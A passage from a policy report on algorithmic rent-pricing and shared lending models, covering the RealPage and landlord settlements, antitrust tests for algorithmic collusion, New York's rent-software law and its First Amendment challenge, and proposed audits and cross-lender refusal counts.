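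RealPage can still use another owner's data for a building with less than two years of history, but only data from a different metropolitan area, and it can't use the same data for competing owners in the same area. It can also make limited use of surveys from before September 30, 2024.

According to the Department, the resulting recommendations rely only on a landlord's own nonpublic data and on public information. But the ban's definition of competitors' data excludes anything a landlord enters into the software. RealPage can't pass those entries on to other landlords or train its models on them. A landlord who learned a competitor's actual rents over the phone could apparently still enter them for their own building, unless another settlement or law forbids it.

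The Department chooses a monitor, whom the court must approve and RealPage must pay. The monitor's job is to check that RealPage follows the rules, which does not include finding out whether rents fall. The monitor can inspect the source code, interview employees and check how RealPage trains its models, and reports to the Department every year. The term is three years, with a possible 18-month extension. The reports will mostly stay confidential, so tenants and researchers may never see them.

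The judgment lasts seven years, though the government can end it after four. RealPage pays no penalty and admits no wrongdoing. It told ProPublica that the settlement formalized changes it had "already made or planned", and The Real Deal's *RealPage settles DOJ antitrust suit* (2025) describes the changes as already in place. If so, RealPage gave up little by settling, which makes the settlement weaker evidence that it expected to lose.

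### The landlords' separate deals

The government's case against the landlords ended one company at a time. The Department of Justice's *U.S. and Plaintiff States v. RealPage, Inc*, a list of filings up to February 2026, shows proposed settlements with Cortland on January 7, 2025, Greystar on August 8 and LivCor on December 23, but none with Camden. Courthouse News reported that the judge approved the Greystar settlement on March 2, 2026. The Department filed a proposed settlement with Willow Bridge on July 6, and PolicyRisk's *Feds Bust Rental Giants for Secret Price-Fixing Scheme* lists a 2026 notice of a proposed judgment that appears to cover Pinnacle.

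Some of these deals are stricter than RealPage's. Cortland may not use competitors' sensitive data even to train a pricing model, according to the Department of Justice. The department's *Proposed Final Judgment* (2026) bars Willow Bridge's own pricing program from combining rent data from different owners' buildings. It also bars the company from asking competitors for nonpublic data to set rents, whether by phone, in meetings or through shared documents, and from agreeing with them to use a particular program. However, Willow Bridge may use any software that meets the terms of RealPage's settlement, including models trained on competitors' old data.

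States negotiated their own settlements. Greystar agreed to pay nine states $7 million. LivCor agreed to pay nine states the same amount in the Colorado Attorney General's *LivCor Consent Judgment* (2026), which the parties filed on June 18. The judge had approved it by June 26, according to MLex's *LivCor deal with states approved by US judge in RealPage litigation* (2026). In a separate suit by the District of Columbia, two landlords agreed to pay $1.4 million and change how they set rents, according to Brown's *D.C. Wins $1.4 Million Settlement in RealPage Rent-Fixing Case* (2026).

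### The renters' settlement and what it proves

The largest payment goes to renters, who sued RealPage and about 50 large apartment owners and managers in late 2022 and early 2023, according to *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters* (Strupp, 2026). On October 15, 2026, a federal court in Tennessee approved settlements that create a $359.9 million fund. The settlements cover people who rented in buildings licensed to use any of RealPage's three pricing programs between October 18, 2018 and November 21, 2025, according to the official settlement website, Angeion Group's *In re RealPage, Inc., Rental Software Antitrust Litigation (No. II)*. Renters have until January 29, 2027 to file claims. RealPage is not on the website's list of settling defendants.

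No court has found after a trial that RealPage broke the law. The landlords who settled with the renters deny wrongdoing, and the court approved the settlements as fair without deciding who was right. Defendants sometimes settle cases they expect to win, because a trial is expensive and they can owe triple damages if they lose an antitrust case. Renters may accept far less than they think they lost because they could lose at trial and get nothing.

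The size of the fund is a poor measure of harm. If Calder-Wang and Kim's estimate that renters overpaid by about $1.26 billion a year held for the whole period, the fund would cover only about 4% of the total. That could mean the renters' case was weak, the estimate is too high, or the renters preferred a guaranteed payment to a risky trial.

The settlements also do not establish that the redesigned software is lawful. The federal judgment lets the government seek further measures within five years if the first ones prove inadequate. It also leaves states free to impose stricter rules, as New York has done, and to pursue their own claims. According to WSOC-TV, North Carolina's case was still active in May 2026, after the federal settlement with RealPage. The state alleges that landlords used RealPage to price about a third of the one- and two-bedroom apartments in the Charlotte, Raleigh and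 Durham areas.

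## What the law forbids and which joint harms it misses

No court had decided whether Yardi's software raised rents when the company won in California. The renters lost because they couldn't show that landlords had agreed to anything. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main federal antitrust law, also requires an agreement. It forbids contracts, combinations and conspiracies that restrain trade, so high prices alone don't violate it.

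### Why antitrust law needs an agreement

Firms in a market with few sellers know that their profits depend on each other's prices, and for that reason they might all charge more without agreeing to. The Supreme Court calls this *conscious parallelism* and treats it as lawful. Judge Waverly Crenshaw sets out this rule in *In re RealPage* (2023), an early ruling in the renters' class action in the US District Court for the Middle District of Tennessee.

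The rule has a practical basis. Landlords can't avoid seeing the rents that nearby buildings advertise. To stop them from following each other's increases, a court would have to either order them to ignore those rents or set rents itself.

An agreement doesn't have to be written down, and courts usually infer one from circumstances. Plaintiffs must show that competitors acted alike and point to at least one *plus factor*, a fact that makes independent action a less likely explanation. The federal appeals court that covers Tennessee gives most weight to whether a firm's conduct would have been against its own interest if it had acted alone. It also considers how uniform the firms' conduct was, whether they could exchange information, and whether they had a common motive.

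At the start of a case, plaintiffs only have to allege facts that make an agreement plausible. After they have seen the defendants' documents, they need evidence that tends to exclude the possibility that the firms acted independently. Many rulings in favour of renters come from the early stage, so they are weak evidence of who would win at trial.

When landlords share a vendor, each has a contract with the vendor but not with the other landlords. Lawyers compare this to a wheel, with the vendor as the hub and the contracts as spokes. The landlords have conspired with each other only if the wheel also has a rim, meaning an understanding among the landlords.

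### Illegal in itself or judged by its effects

Plaintiffs must also show that the agreement restrained trade unreasonably. Some agreements, including ordinary price fixing between competitors, are illegal in themselves, or *per se*. In those cases, plaintiffs don't have to prove that the agreement harmed competition, and defendants can't argue that it did some good.

Courts judge most other agreements by their effects, under the *rule of reason*. Plaintiffs have to show that the agreement harmed competition in a particular market, often by proving that the defendants had the power to raise prices there. Defendants can respond that the agreement had a legitimate benefit, and plaintiffs can answer that a less harmful arrangement would have achieved it.

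The choice of test matters a lot for rents because the effect seems to be small. Calder-Wang and Kim estimate it at 1.4% of the average rent, but that figure depends on debatable assumptions about demand and costs. Renters could also show market power far more easily in Irvine, where most of the buildings in the data used pricing software, than in Milwaukee, where few did. If the agreement is illegal in itself, landlords can't escape liability by disputing the effect on rents or their market power, though renters would still need to estimate the overcharge to claim damages.

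Two federal judges chose different tests for similar allegations. In December 2023 Judge Crenshaw found it plausible that landlords using RealPage had an agreement, but applied the rule of reason, partly because they had not completely handed over their pricing. A year later, in *Duffy v. Yardi Systems, Inc* (2024), Judge Robert Lasnik of the US District Court for the Western District of Washington treated a similar alleged scheme as illegal in itself. Until then, according to Foley & Lardner's *Federal Court Applies Antitrust Standard of Per Se Illegality* (2025), courts had applied the rule of reason to such claims at the pleading stage.

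Lasnik relied on *Interstate Circuit*, a 1939 Supreme Court case. A cinema operator had written to eight film distributors, naming all eight as recipients, and asked each to impose the same restrictions on competing cinemas. The distributors did so, though nobody could prove that they had discussed the request. The Court held that it was enough for a conspiracy that each took part knowing that the others had been invited and that the plan needed their cooperation.

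Lasnik saw Yardi's alleged advertising as a similar invitation. It promised higher rents than landlords could get in a competitive market, and existing customers said publicly that they no longer worried about competitors undercutting them. A landlord who signed up and handed over confidential data could therefore be accepting the invitation, even without meeting the other landlords.

Lasnik had to assume that the renters had described the software correctly. In the California case, a similar description did not match Yardi's source code. The Washington case has since narrowed, according to Multifamily Dive. The 2024 ruling is therefore better evidence of how a court could find an agreement than of what Yardi's customers did.

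The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, took a different approach in *Gibson v. Cendyn* in August 2025. Hotels on the Las Vegas Strip had licensed the same pricing software, and guests sued. On appeal, the guests argued that the separate licences, taken together, raised room rates. They did not appeal the dismissal of their claim that the hotels had agreed with each other.

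The court faced a question close to whether firms that each comply with the law can break it jointly, and it answered no. The guests had not claimed that the software passed one hotel's confidential data to another, and each hotel could ignore the recommendations. The licences therefore didn't restrain competition between the hotels, so the court didn't need to choose between the two tests.

The reasoning in *Gibson* is incomplete as economics, because a vendor that recommends prices that maximize its customers' joint profit can weaken competition between them without passing on any data or requiring anyone to accept its recommendations. The decision also doesn't settle cases where landlords knowingly pool nonpublic data. Even before the appeal, the law firm Holland & Knight (2024) described courts as distinguishing software that bases its recommendations on competitors' private data from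 software that doesn't.

### Three ways to the same high rent

Suppose the landlords in each of three cities end up charging the rent that maximizes their joint profit. In the first city they pool nonpublic data through a vendor, in the second they use the same tool with public data, and in the third each landlord has its own AI agent. Tenants pay the same in all three, but their legal positions differ greatly.

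Tenants have the best case where landlords pool nonpublic data. Crenshaw found the most persuasive evidence of an agreement in the fact that each landlord supplied its data knowing that RealPage would require the same from competing landlords. Tenants can also challenge the data exchange separately. Mondaq's *Quick Update on Algorithmic Pricing* explains that exchanging information is illegal in itself if it facilitates price fixing, and that courts otherwise judge it by its effects. Tenants could therefore win without proving that landlords agreed on rents, by proving that they agreed to share data and that the sharing harmed competition.

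Nine states are making such claims against RealPage, and a court refused to dismiss their case around the end of September 2026, according to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Announces Court Win in Continuing Antitrust Lawsuit Against RealPage* (2026).

Still, pooled data is weaker evidence of an agreement on rents than Crenshaw and Lasnik suggest. A landlord may contribute data to get competitors' data in return, without expecting them to charge more. Lenders report loans to credit bureaus, and insurers send claims records to ISO, for much the same reason. To show that landlords also agreed on rents, plaintiffs need further evidence, such as the price floors in RealPage's software or the messages between its customers.

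*Gibson* and Yardi's victory in California suggest that tenants in the city where the tool uses public data would probably lose. The tenants could win if they found that the landlords had agreed among themselves to follow the recommendations. They might also have a case if the vendor had promoted the tool as a way for landlords to stop undercutting each other, since signing up could then count as accepting an invitation to do so.

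Antitrust law is hardest to apply to the city with separate agents. When two pricing programs punish each other's price cuts, as in the experiments by Calvano and colleagues, economists call it collusion. A court looks for a common understanding between the firms, and landlords who each told an agent to maximize profit don't have one. If their managers notice that rents stay high and leave the agents running, that is probably still conscious parallelism.

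Other federal rules don't fill this gap. The Federal Trade Commission can act against unfair methods of competition without proving an agreement. But in 1984 an appeals court overturned a commission order against makers of a petrol additive who had independently adopted similar pricing practices. The court required evidence that the companies meant to harm competition or lacked an independent, legitimate business reason. A landlord whose agent seeks a higher profit has such a reason.

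The law against monopolization doesn't require an agreement, but it covers only firms that have a monopoly or are close to getting one. Few landlords have that large a share of a city's apartments. The Department of Justice accused RealPage of monopolizing the market for pricing software, not the market for apartments.

### Lenders that refuse the same people

If lenders agreed to refuse a particular borrower, antitrust law could treat the agreement as a boycott. Using the same score is not such an agreement. In 1925 the Supreme Court ruled that cement makers hadn't broken the law by exchanging information about customers who hadn't paid their debts, because the government hadn't shown that the companies had agreed on how to use it.

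Borrowers and renters can turn to the laws against discrimination. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act covers lending, and the Fair Housing Act covers rentals and mortgages. Both forbid deliberate discrimination based on race, sex and certain other characteristics. Some claims concern *disparate impact*, where a neutral rule disadvantages a protected group without anyone intending it.

A disparate-impact case typically has three steps. The plaintiff shows that a particular practice causes a disparity. The defendant shows that the practice serves a legitimate purpose. The plaintiff can still win by showing that a less discriminatory practice would serve the purpose as well.

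These steps apply to one firm's practice at a time. In the earlier example based on Gradwohl and colleagues' work, two lenders shared a model only for group B, so good borrowers in that group were five times as likely as those in group A to end up without a loan. A plaintiff suing either lender would fail at the start, because each lender treats good borrowers in the two groups alike.

Looking for a less discriminatory practice wouldn't help. If one lender replaced the shared model with an equally accurate one whose errors were unrelated to the other lender's, the share of good borrowers in group B whom both lenders refuse would fall from 20% to 4%, reducing the disparity in the market. But the lender that switched would still refuse 20% of the group's good borrowers, so a court that looks only at that lender's figures would see no improvement.

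Many people whom every lender refuses couldn't sue for discrimination unless they could show that the practice falls more heavily on a protected group. Neither a thin credit file nor someone else's eviction record is a protected characteristic.

Suing the vendor comes closer to addressing the joint effect. In *Louis v. SafeRent Solutions*, the judge let renters pursue a disparate-impact claim under the Fair Housing Act against the screening company, although landlords made the final decisions. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act is less useful because it applies to creditors, and a company that only sells scores probably isn't one.

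The Fair Credit Reporting Act can help when an applicant's file contains a mistake. It requires credit bureaus and tenant-screening companies to use reasonable procedures to ensure accuracy and to investigate disputed records. A lender or landlord that refuses an applicant because of a report must identify the company that supplied it. One successful dispute can correct what many lenders see, though the applicant may have to repeat it with other companies that hold the same error. The Act doesn't help when the file is accurate but the model's prediction about the applicant is wrong.

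### Federal rules on unintended discrimination

Federal agencies have largely withdrawn from disparate-impact enforcement. In April 2025 President Trump ordered them to abandon it as far as the law allows. In November the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which writes the rules under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, proposed a rule stating that the Act doesn't cover unintended discrimination. It appears to have adopted that rule in April 2026, effective in July. The Department of Housing and Urban Development proposed in January 2026 to delete its own disparate-impact regulation and leave the matter to the courts.

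The Supreme Court held in 2015 that the Fair Housing Act covers unintended discrimination, so an agency can't take away the right to sue over it. Renters and mortgage applicants can therefore still bring these claims, though with less help from the government. The Court has never decided whether the Equal Credit Opportunity Act also covers unintended discrimination, so someone refused a car loan or a credit card has a much less certain claim.

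Some states enforce their own rules. In July 2025 Massachusetts reached a $2.5 million settlement with Earnest, a student lender. The state alleged that Earnest's underwriting disadvantaged Black and Hispanic applicants, partly because its model considered the average default rate at an applicant's college. The case concerned only Earnest's lending, not the combined effect of similar models at several lenders.

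### New state and city laws

California's AB 325, which took effect in January 2026, applies to all industries. It covers any *common pricing algorithm*, meaning a method used by two or more people that relies on competitors' data, public or nonpublic, to influence a price or another commercial term. But using such an algorithm is illegal only if it is part of an agreement to restrain trade or if someone coerces another person into adopting its recommendations.

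The rule on coercion is the larger change because it doesn't require an agreement between competitors, but the law doesn't define coercion. A vendor that threatened to cut off customers who rejected its prices would probably be at risk. It is less clear whether making managers justify each rejection in writing would count as coercion.

AB 325 also makes it easier to start a lawsuit, because plaintiffs do not have to allege facts that tend to rule out the possibility that the defendants acted independently. Crenshaw had already declined to require such facts at the start of the federal case against RealPage. The new rule would not have helped the renters who sued Yardi in California, because their case survived the early stage and failed once the source code was in evidence.

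New York went further, but only for housing. According to Paul, Weiss' *New York Restricts Use of Algorithms in Setting Residential Rents* (2025), the state amended the Donnelly Act, its antitrust law, to cover software that performs a "coordinating function". This roughly means collecting data from two or more landlords, processing it and recommending rents or other lease terms. One provision prohibits facilitating an agreement between landlords not to compete, including by supplying such software. Another prohibits landlords from setting rents based on the software's recommendations, so the state doesn't have to prove separately that they agreed not to compete.

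Multifamily Dive (2026), citing the law firm Wilson Sonsini, notes that New York's law treats old and current data alike, although courts usually consider old data less harmful. RealPage's federal settlement lets it train models on old leases, so the company could comply with the settlement and still break New York's law. The article also lists bans in Jersey City, Providence, Philadelphia, Minneapolis, San Francisco and Seattle.

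| Situation | Federal law | California's AB 325 | New York's law as written |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landlords pool nonpublic data | Illegal if plaintiffs prove an agreement on rents, or an agreement to share data that harmed competition | Illegal with an agreement or coercion | Illegal |
| Landlords use one tool with public data | Usually legal | Illegal with an agreement or coercion | Probably illegal |
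| Separate agents learn to keep rents high | Usually legal | Usually legal | Unclear if the agents use competitors' advertised rents |
| Lenders refuse the same people because of a shared score | Usually legal, unless a lender or vendor discriminates or mishandles errors in a file | Usually legal | Not covered |

A credit score might fit California's definition of a common pricing algorithm, because it uses records from competing lenders and influences interest rates. But lenders that independently choose the same score haven't agreed to restrain trade, and the law isn't aimed at refusals to lend.

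### RealPage v. James

RealPage sued New York's attorney general, Letitia James, in November 2025, before the law took effect that December. In its *Memorandum of Law in Support of Its Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2025), the company calls the law the "Rent Advice Statute" and argues that a recommended rent is advice and that the First Amendment protects lawful advice. Patterson Belknap's *The Uncertain Fate of Algorithmic Pricing* (2026) reports that RealPage accused the state of restricting speech based on its content, viewpoint and speaker. Courts usually apply their strictest test to such restrictions.

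James replied that the lawsuit would undermine antitrust enforcement and loosen long-standing limits on commercial speech, May (2026) reported in *RealPage rent-setting ban challenge could erode antitrust laws, New York AG says*.

On September 29, 2026, Judge Valerie Caproni temporarily blocked the provision that forbids landlords from setting rents based on the software's recommendations. The lawyer Peter Devlin explains the decision in *A Recent SDNY Decision Sets Up a First Amendment Test*. Caproni held that the recommendations are commercial speech, even though software generates them. Commercial speech gets less protection than political speech, but a state that restricts it must still pass intermediate scrutiny, which requires a reasonable fit between the law and its goals. Caproni found that the provision would probably fail this test.

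RealPage won without getting the stronger free-speech protection it has sought elsewhere. In its suit against Berkeley's ban, it carefully distinguished its recommendations from commercial speech, according to the Open Markets Institute's *RealPage Claims Berkeley Ban on Algorithmic Rent-Setting Violated Its Free Speech*.

The decision is preliminary, and Judge Caproni called it a "close call". Law360's *RealPage Wins Injunction Against NY Rent Software Law* reports that the judge considered RealPage only "marginally" likely to prevail. Law360's *NY Asks Court To Undo RealPage's Software Law Injunction* reports that by mid-October the state had asked the court to reconsider and lift the injunction. RealPage had filed its opposition by the end of the month.

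Other New York laws have survived similar challenges. The federal appeals court for New York applied intermediate scrutiny to New York City's limits on brokers' fees and upheld them (Public Citizen, *Second Circuit rejects constitutional challenges to NYC broker fee law*). In October 2025 another judge in Caproni's court dismissed a challenge to a state law that makes sellers disclose when an algorithm has used a customer's personal data to set a price (Clark Hill, *NY Algorithmic Pricing Act Withstands First Amendment Challenge*). The disclosure law is easier to defend because sellers can keep using their pricing methods as long as they tell customers.

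Landlords who agree to fix prices still have no First Amendment protection after Caproni's ruling, even if they carry out the agreement through recommendations. The blocked provision is harder for New York to defend because it applies to landlords who follow a recommendation, without requiring separate proof that they conspired.

### Should pricing tools be banned?

The best argument for a ban is that software can weaken competition without leaving evidence of an agreement. A landlord might in good faith follow recommendations meant to maximize landlords' joint profit, and tenants would still pay more. A ban on a type of software is also simpler to enforce, because an inspector can check what data a program uses without working out what landlords understood about each other.

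Supporters also dispute that the recommendations are only advice. The Open Markets Institute cites a lawsuit in which Arizona estimates that landlords follow more than 90% of them and alleges that landlords who deviate too often risk losing access to the software. Harrington and Ortner's model includes the same threat. Arizona's estimate is hard to reconcile with the Department of Justice's 40–50%, though Arizona and the Department may define acceptance differently.

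Opponents of a ban can point out that landlords using the software charged lower rents in the 2009 recession. A ban meant to prevent an average overcharge of about $25 a month could also remove this benefit, leaving some tenants worse off in the next recession. Existing estimates don't show whether tenants would gain or lose from a ban over a whole economic cycle.

Limiting software to public data could also raise the rents it recommends. In a statement that Rico quotes, RealPage's lawyer says the nonpublic data include rents that are typically lower than advertised ones. An apartment advertised at $1,800 a month with one month free costs $1,650 a month over a year. A program that uses only advertised rents may overestimate what competitors charge and recommend too high a rent. Developers could correct for typical discounts, but they would have less information about when discounts change.

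A legislature that wants a ban has to decide how broad to make it. A narrow ban like San Francisco's, on tools that use competitors' nonpublic data, is easier to justify as a measure against collusion, but the findings for LRO suggest that landlords might comply and keep charging the same rents. A broader law like New York's would cover more tools, but it would also restrict more recommendations that may be harmless, making it harder to defend under the First Amendment.

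## How joint effects could be monitored and reduced

To detect joint effects on lending or rents, a regulator needs records from many firms. One lender's files don't show whether the people it refused got a loan elsewhere, and one landlord's records don't show what its rents would have been if nearby buildings had used different software.

### Who holds the data

Most of the missing information exists, but different organizations hold it.

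| Check | Data needed | Who holds the data |
|---|---|---|
| Penetration compared with rents and occupancy | Each building's software, rents after discounts, vacancies | Vendors and landlords |
| Conduct test | The same, plus data on renters' choices and on what apartments cost to run | Landlords, data companies, the census |
| Audit of a pricing program | Every price it set, the resulting sales, and the probability it gave each possible price | The vendor, or the firm that runs the program |
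| Count of repeated refusals | One person's applications to several firms, the decisions, and later repayment | Lenders, landlords, screening vendors and credit bureaus, each in part |

The largest public source on refusals is US mortgage disclosure data. Under the Home Mortgage Disclosure Act, most mortgage lenders report each application, their decision and, for refusals, the main reasons. The public file includes income, race and neighbourhood, so researchers can compare refusal rates between lenders or groups. But it doesn't identify applicants, so someone refused by three lenders appears as three unrelated applications. Regulators also see credit scores, dates and property addresses, which would let them match some applications, though probably not those of a buyer who applied for a loan on a different house the second time. Neither version records whether borrowers repaid.

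Vendors' records can make it easier to link one person's applications to different companies. Bommasani and colleagues could follow job applicants from one employer to the next because pymetrics, a hiring vendor, gave each person a unique number. Official employment data wouldn't have worked, because employers report only totals. Bommasani and colleagues recommend that agencies consider using their investigative powers to get vendors' records. For mortgages, Fannie Mae receives applications from many lenders through Desktop Underwriter, so the company or its regulator could probably link a borrower's applications in a similar way. Credit bureaus have some of the data needed, because they record when a lender checks a file and whether a new loan follows. If no loan follows, they can't tell whether the lender refused or the applicant changed their mind.

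Relying on vendors to volunteer data is risky. Bommasani and colleagues worry that their findings will discourage other companies from sharing data, and they suggest that legislators consider requiring companies to give researchers access to it, as the European Union does for very large online platforms.

No equivalent of the mortgage data exists for renters. A city that already registers rental buildings could at least add a question to its form asking each landlord which pricing and screening software they use. The answers would replace the customer lists that researchers have had to compile by hand.

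### Three checks on rents

The cheapest check is to track how widely each rent-setting product is used. A city that knew which product each building used could compare vacancies and rents after discounts across neighbourhoods every few months. If rents rose and occupancy fell in buildings using a product as it spread, the city would know where to look more closely, though rising costs could also be the cause.

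A conduct test takes more work, because economists first have to estimate how renters choose between buildings. An agency that can demand records could run a more reliable test than academic researchers can, because it could compare the inferred costs with landlords' accounts. If a landlord pricing for its own profit would charge the observed rent only if its cost were $800 per apartment, and the accounts show about $400, it is unlikely that the landlord was pricing that way, unless the building was full or the landlord was holding out for a better-paying tenant.

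The most expensive check is to audit the pricing program itself. The court-appointed monitor can already inspect RealPage's code, but only to check compliance with the settlement.

### Auditing a pricing program

In *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion*, Hartline, Long and Zhang (2024) propose auditing a pricing program using records of the prices it set while in use. They see problems with reading the program's code or running it on invented data. An auditor can learn little from a neural network's code about how it will behave, and a program may behave differently during a test, as the software in Volkswagen's diesel cars did.

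A competing seller charges the price that is best for itself, given what its rivals charge. The auditor therefore looks for profit that the seller gave up. For each price p that the seller used, the auditor finds the replacement p′ that would have earned the most on the same occasions. The average gain from making all these replacements is the seller's *regret*:

regret = average of [(p′ − c) × x(p′) − (p − c) × x(p)]

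Here c is the unit cost, and x(p) is how many units the seller would sell at price p, given rivals' prices at the time. A seller passes if its regret is close to zero.

In the earlier example of two buildings on one street, a landlord earns $32,000 a month when both charge $1,200. It would have earned $36,000 by charging $1,000 while the other stayed at $1,200, so its regret is $4,000 and it fails the test. When both charge the own-profit rent of $933, the landlord could not have earned more at any other rent, so it passes.

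Although the audit examines one seller at a time, it can reveal a joint effect. A seller can pass no matter what its rivals do, and if all of them pass, none is giving up much profit to keep prices high. Because the audit doesn't depend on intent, it would also catch landlords who reached high rents by mistake, for example because their software underestimated how many tenants they would lose if they alone raised rents.

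For each price the seller charged, the auditor has to check whether a different price would have earned more on those same occasions. Comparing the seller's total earnings with what one fixed price would have earned is too lenient. In an example from Hartline and colleagues, two sellers have costs of 10 and 20 cents and would charge about 50 and 55 cents if they competed. Instead, the second charges 66 cents. The first can recognize buyers who would pay no more than 50 cents for either product, and it charges them 30 cents and everyone else 66. No single price would have earned the first seller more overall, so it would pass the lenient test. But it would have earned more by charging 60 cents whenever it charged 66, so it fails the full audit.

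To estimate what would have happened at other prices, the auditor needs the program to choose prices partly at random and to record the probabilities. If the program charged $1,000 a random 5% of the time, each lease signed at that rent counts 20 times in the estimate for always charging $1,000. The original audit required every possible price to have some chance of being used. *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined* (Hartline, Wang and Zhang, 2025) drops that requirement. For a price the seller never tried, the auditor assumes the highest sales that the data allow, so missing data count against the seller.

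### What the audit would miss

A seller can pass the audit by appearing to have higher costs than it does. If each apartment cost $800 instead of $400, a rent of $1,200 would be the best reply to a neighbour who charges $1,200, and the landlord's regret would be zero. In simulations by Hartline and colleagues, learning programs that had settled on high prices failed when the auditor knew their costs fairly precisely, but passed when it allowed for much higher costs. An upper limit on plausible costs helps. If the auditor accepts no cost above $500, the landlord's regret at $1,200 is still $2,250 a month. Regulators could also require vendors to log the costs that customers enter. A seller can also pass by ignoring information that would have led it to charge less.

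Small amounts of coordination are hard to detect because profit changes very little near the best price. If both landlords charge 1.4% more than the own-profit rent, about the size of the effect Calder-Wang and Kim estimate, each gives up less than $10 a month on a profit of nearly $29,000. An audit would need an enormous amount of data to detect a difference that small.

*The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms* (Hartline, 2026) gives a formula for how much data the original audit needs. Halving the tolerated regret quadruples the amount. With ten possible prices, each used at least 5% of the time, and a tolerance of 5% of the highest price, the formula gives tens of millions of pricing decisions, ignoring an unspecified constant. This is a worst-case guarantee, and less data might be enough, but a landlord who sets a rent once a day will never make close to that many decisions. Hartline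 and colleagues say the audit suits online markets with frequent sales.

The audit can also fail sellers who aren't colluding, because a landlord that prices badly gives up profit too. Hartline and colleagues think this is acceptable, since good pricing programs are easy to get. It is less acceptable in housing, because the audit counts each period's profit separately and would treat holding an apartment for a better-paying tenant as a mistake. The audit would also require landlords to charge some tenants randomly chosen rents, which tenants may reasonably dislike.

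*Auditing Algorithmic Collusion from Strategy Graphs* (2026) proposes auditing pricing programs by mapping the strategies they have learned, without price records or demand estimates. In simulations, some features of these maps correlated with how collusive the outcome was. An auditor would need access to the programs' learned strategies, and real programs consider far more situations than the simulated ones. In one of the tests, each seller could choose from only five prices.

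For rents, tracking penetration and running conduct tests look more practical for now than an audit based on regret, which could work sooner for online shops.

### Counting people whom every lender refuses

A regulator could link applications across lenders to count the people whom every lender refuses. Suppose 1,000 creditworthy people each apply to the same three lenders, and each lender wrongly refuses 20% of them. If the lenders' errors are unrelated, all three will refuse about 8 people (0.2³ × 1,000), and chance variation will usually leave the count between 3 and 14. The count will be 200 if the lenders make exactly the same errors.

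Suppose the regulator finds 60. That is far too many to occur by chance, so the lenders' errors overlap. The lenders may share a model, or some applicants may be harder to assess. The table shows two ways to get the same count when 250 of the applicants have thin credit files and 750 have thick ones.

| | Thin files each lender refuses | Thick files each lender refuses | Expected refusals by all three | Actual refusals by all three |
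|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thin files explain the count | 62% (155 people) | 6% (45 people) | 60 | 60 |
| Thin files explain little | 32% (80 people) | 16% (120 people) | 11 | 60 |

Each lender refuses 200 people in both rows. The expected figures assume that the lenders' errors are unrelated among people with the same kind of file. The difficulty of judging thin files accounts for all 60 refusals in the first row but only 11 in the second. The other 49 need another explanation, such as a shared model or an error in a shared record.

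The regulator should choose the categories before looking at the results, because a flexible enough adjustment for difficulty can explain away any amount of agreement, as Jo and colleagues proved for language models. The 60 people still have no loan even if there is an innocent explanation for the lenders' decisions.

An investigator would next find out why the lenders refused them. US lenders have to give refused applicants specific reasons. If all three cite the same unpaid debt, the investigator can check whether the debt is real. If the applicants' files are accurate, the investigator can run them through a different model. If that model accepts many of the 60 without accepting more bad borrowers, that would suggest the original models share a flaw.

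In practice, few applicants would have decisions from all three lenders, because most people stop applying once a lender accepts them and some give up after one refusal. The regulator could avoid this by having all three lenders' systems assess the same 1,000 files, much as pymetrics did in the hiring study. This is cheap when a formula makes the decision. But it leaves out human judgment, and a language-model agent might assess the same file differently each time.

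It is harder to know which refused applicants were creditworthy. A regulator could check how refused borrowers handled their other debts over the next two years. That is an imperfect guide, since someone who keeps up with a car loan might still have struggled with a mortgage.

### What financial authorities track now

The Financial Stability Board's *Monitoring Adoption of Artificial Intelligence and Related Vulnerabilities in the Financial Sector* (2025) reports on a survey of the board's members that drew 28 responses, from authorities in 19 jurisdictions and one international organization. Most respondents collect data on how widely firms use AI, but only a few look for correlated behaviour, such as patterns in AI-driven decisions. Fewer than half collect monitoring data every year, and none do so more often.

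The Board says that no direct measures of how firms' AI models interact are available, so it suggests indirect ones. The most relevant to lending is the number of firms that use each common pre-trained model or source of training data. Another is how much autonomy firms give AI in credit decisions. Counting the firms that use each model may be difficult. When firms modify a vendor's model, some report it as the vendor's and others as their own, so a survey could miss much of the overlap.

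These indicators were designed to protect financial stability, and the Board's main concern is that firms will trade alike and destabilize markets. None of them would show how many people are refused by every lender.

The Financial Stability Board's next document, *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), a consultation published in June, was about individual firms. The final version followed in October, according to DIGIT's *12 Steps to Safer AI Adoption in Financial Services* (2026). The consultation lists 12 voluntary practices on matters such as board oversight, data quality, testing and managing vendors, including watching for too much dependence on a few vendors. But a bank could follow all 12 and still refuse the same good borrowers as its competitors, because it cannot see their decisions.

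### Older or coarser data for pricing tools

The main alternative to banning pricing tools is to limit the data they can use, as RealPage's settlement does. A vendor with only old data can't see which landlord cut its rent last week, so it is less able to discourage undercutting.

Rents may follow the market more slowly if pricing software can't use competitors' recent leases. In a slump, for example, the software may take longer to recommend a rent cut. The delay should be modest, because each landlord still has current data on its own applications and vacancies.

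One objection is that the limits may not achieve much, as the findings for LRO suggest. Another is that a rule against producing any information that helps programs respond to each other would also rule out programs that might find competitive prices. *The Computable but Not Learnable Information-Value-Free Equilibria and Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion* (Hartline, Wang and Zhang, 2026) proves that, in some markets, programs that learn to make the best use of their own results can't avoid producing such information, even if they never exchange data.

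This is a good argument against requiring pricing algorithms to be completely independent of each other, but it gives little reason to oppose RealPage's settlement. The proof uses specially constructed cases, as Hartline and colleagues acknowledge, and concerns information that programs get from their own sales, whereas the settlement limits a vendor's ability to pass one landlord's private records to another's pricing program. Hartline and colleagues favour closer scrutiny of shared vendors and of data flows that pool competitors' sensitive information, combined with audits and a *safe harbour* (legal protection for programs that pass).

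### More varied decisions about applicants

Making firms' decisions more varied, or correcting more of them afterwards, could reduce refusals. Limiting the data lenders have would be the wrong remedy, because lenders with less information make more mistakes.

**Different models.** A single lender whose errors differ from the others' can greatly reduce the number of good applicants who are refused everywhere. Suppose two of the three lenders in the regulator's example both refuse the same 90 good applicants, and the third refuses 60 of those 90. If the third lender switched to an equally accurate model with unrelated errors, it would refuse 20% of the 90, and the number with no loan would fall from 60 to 18.

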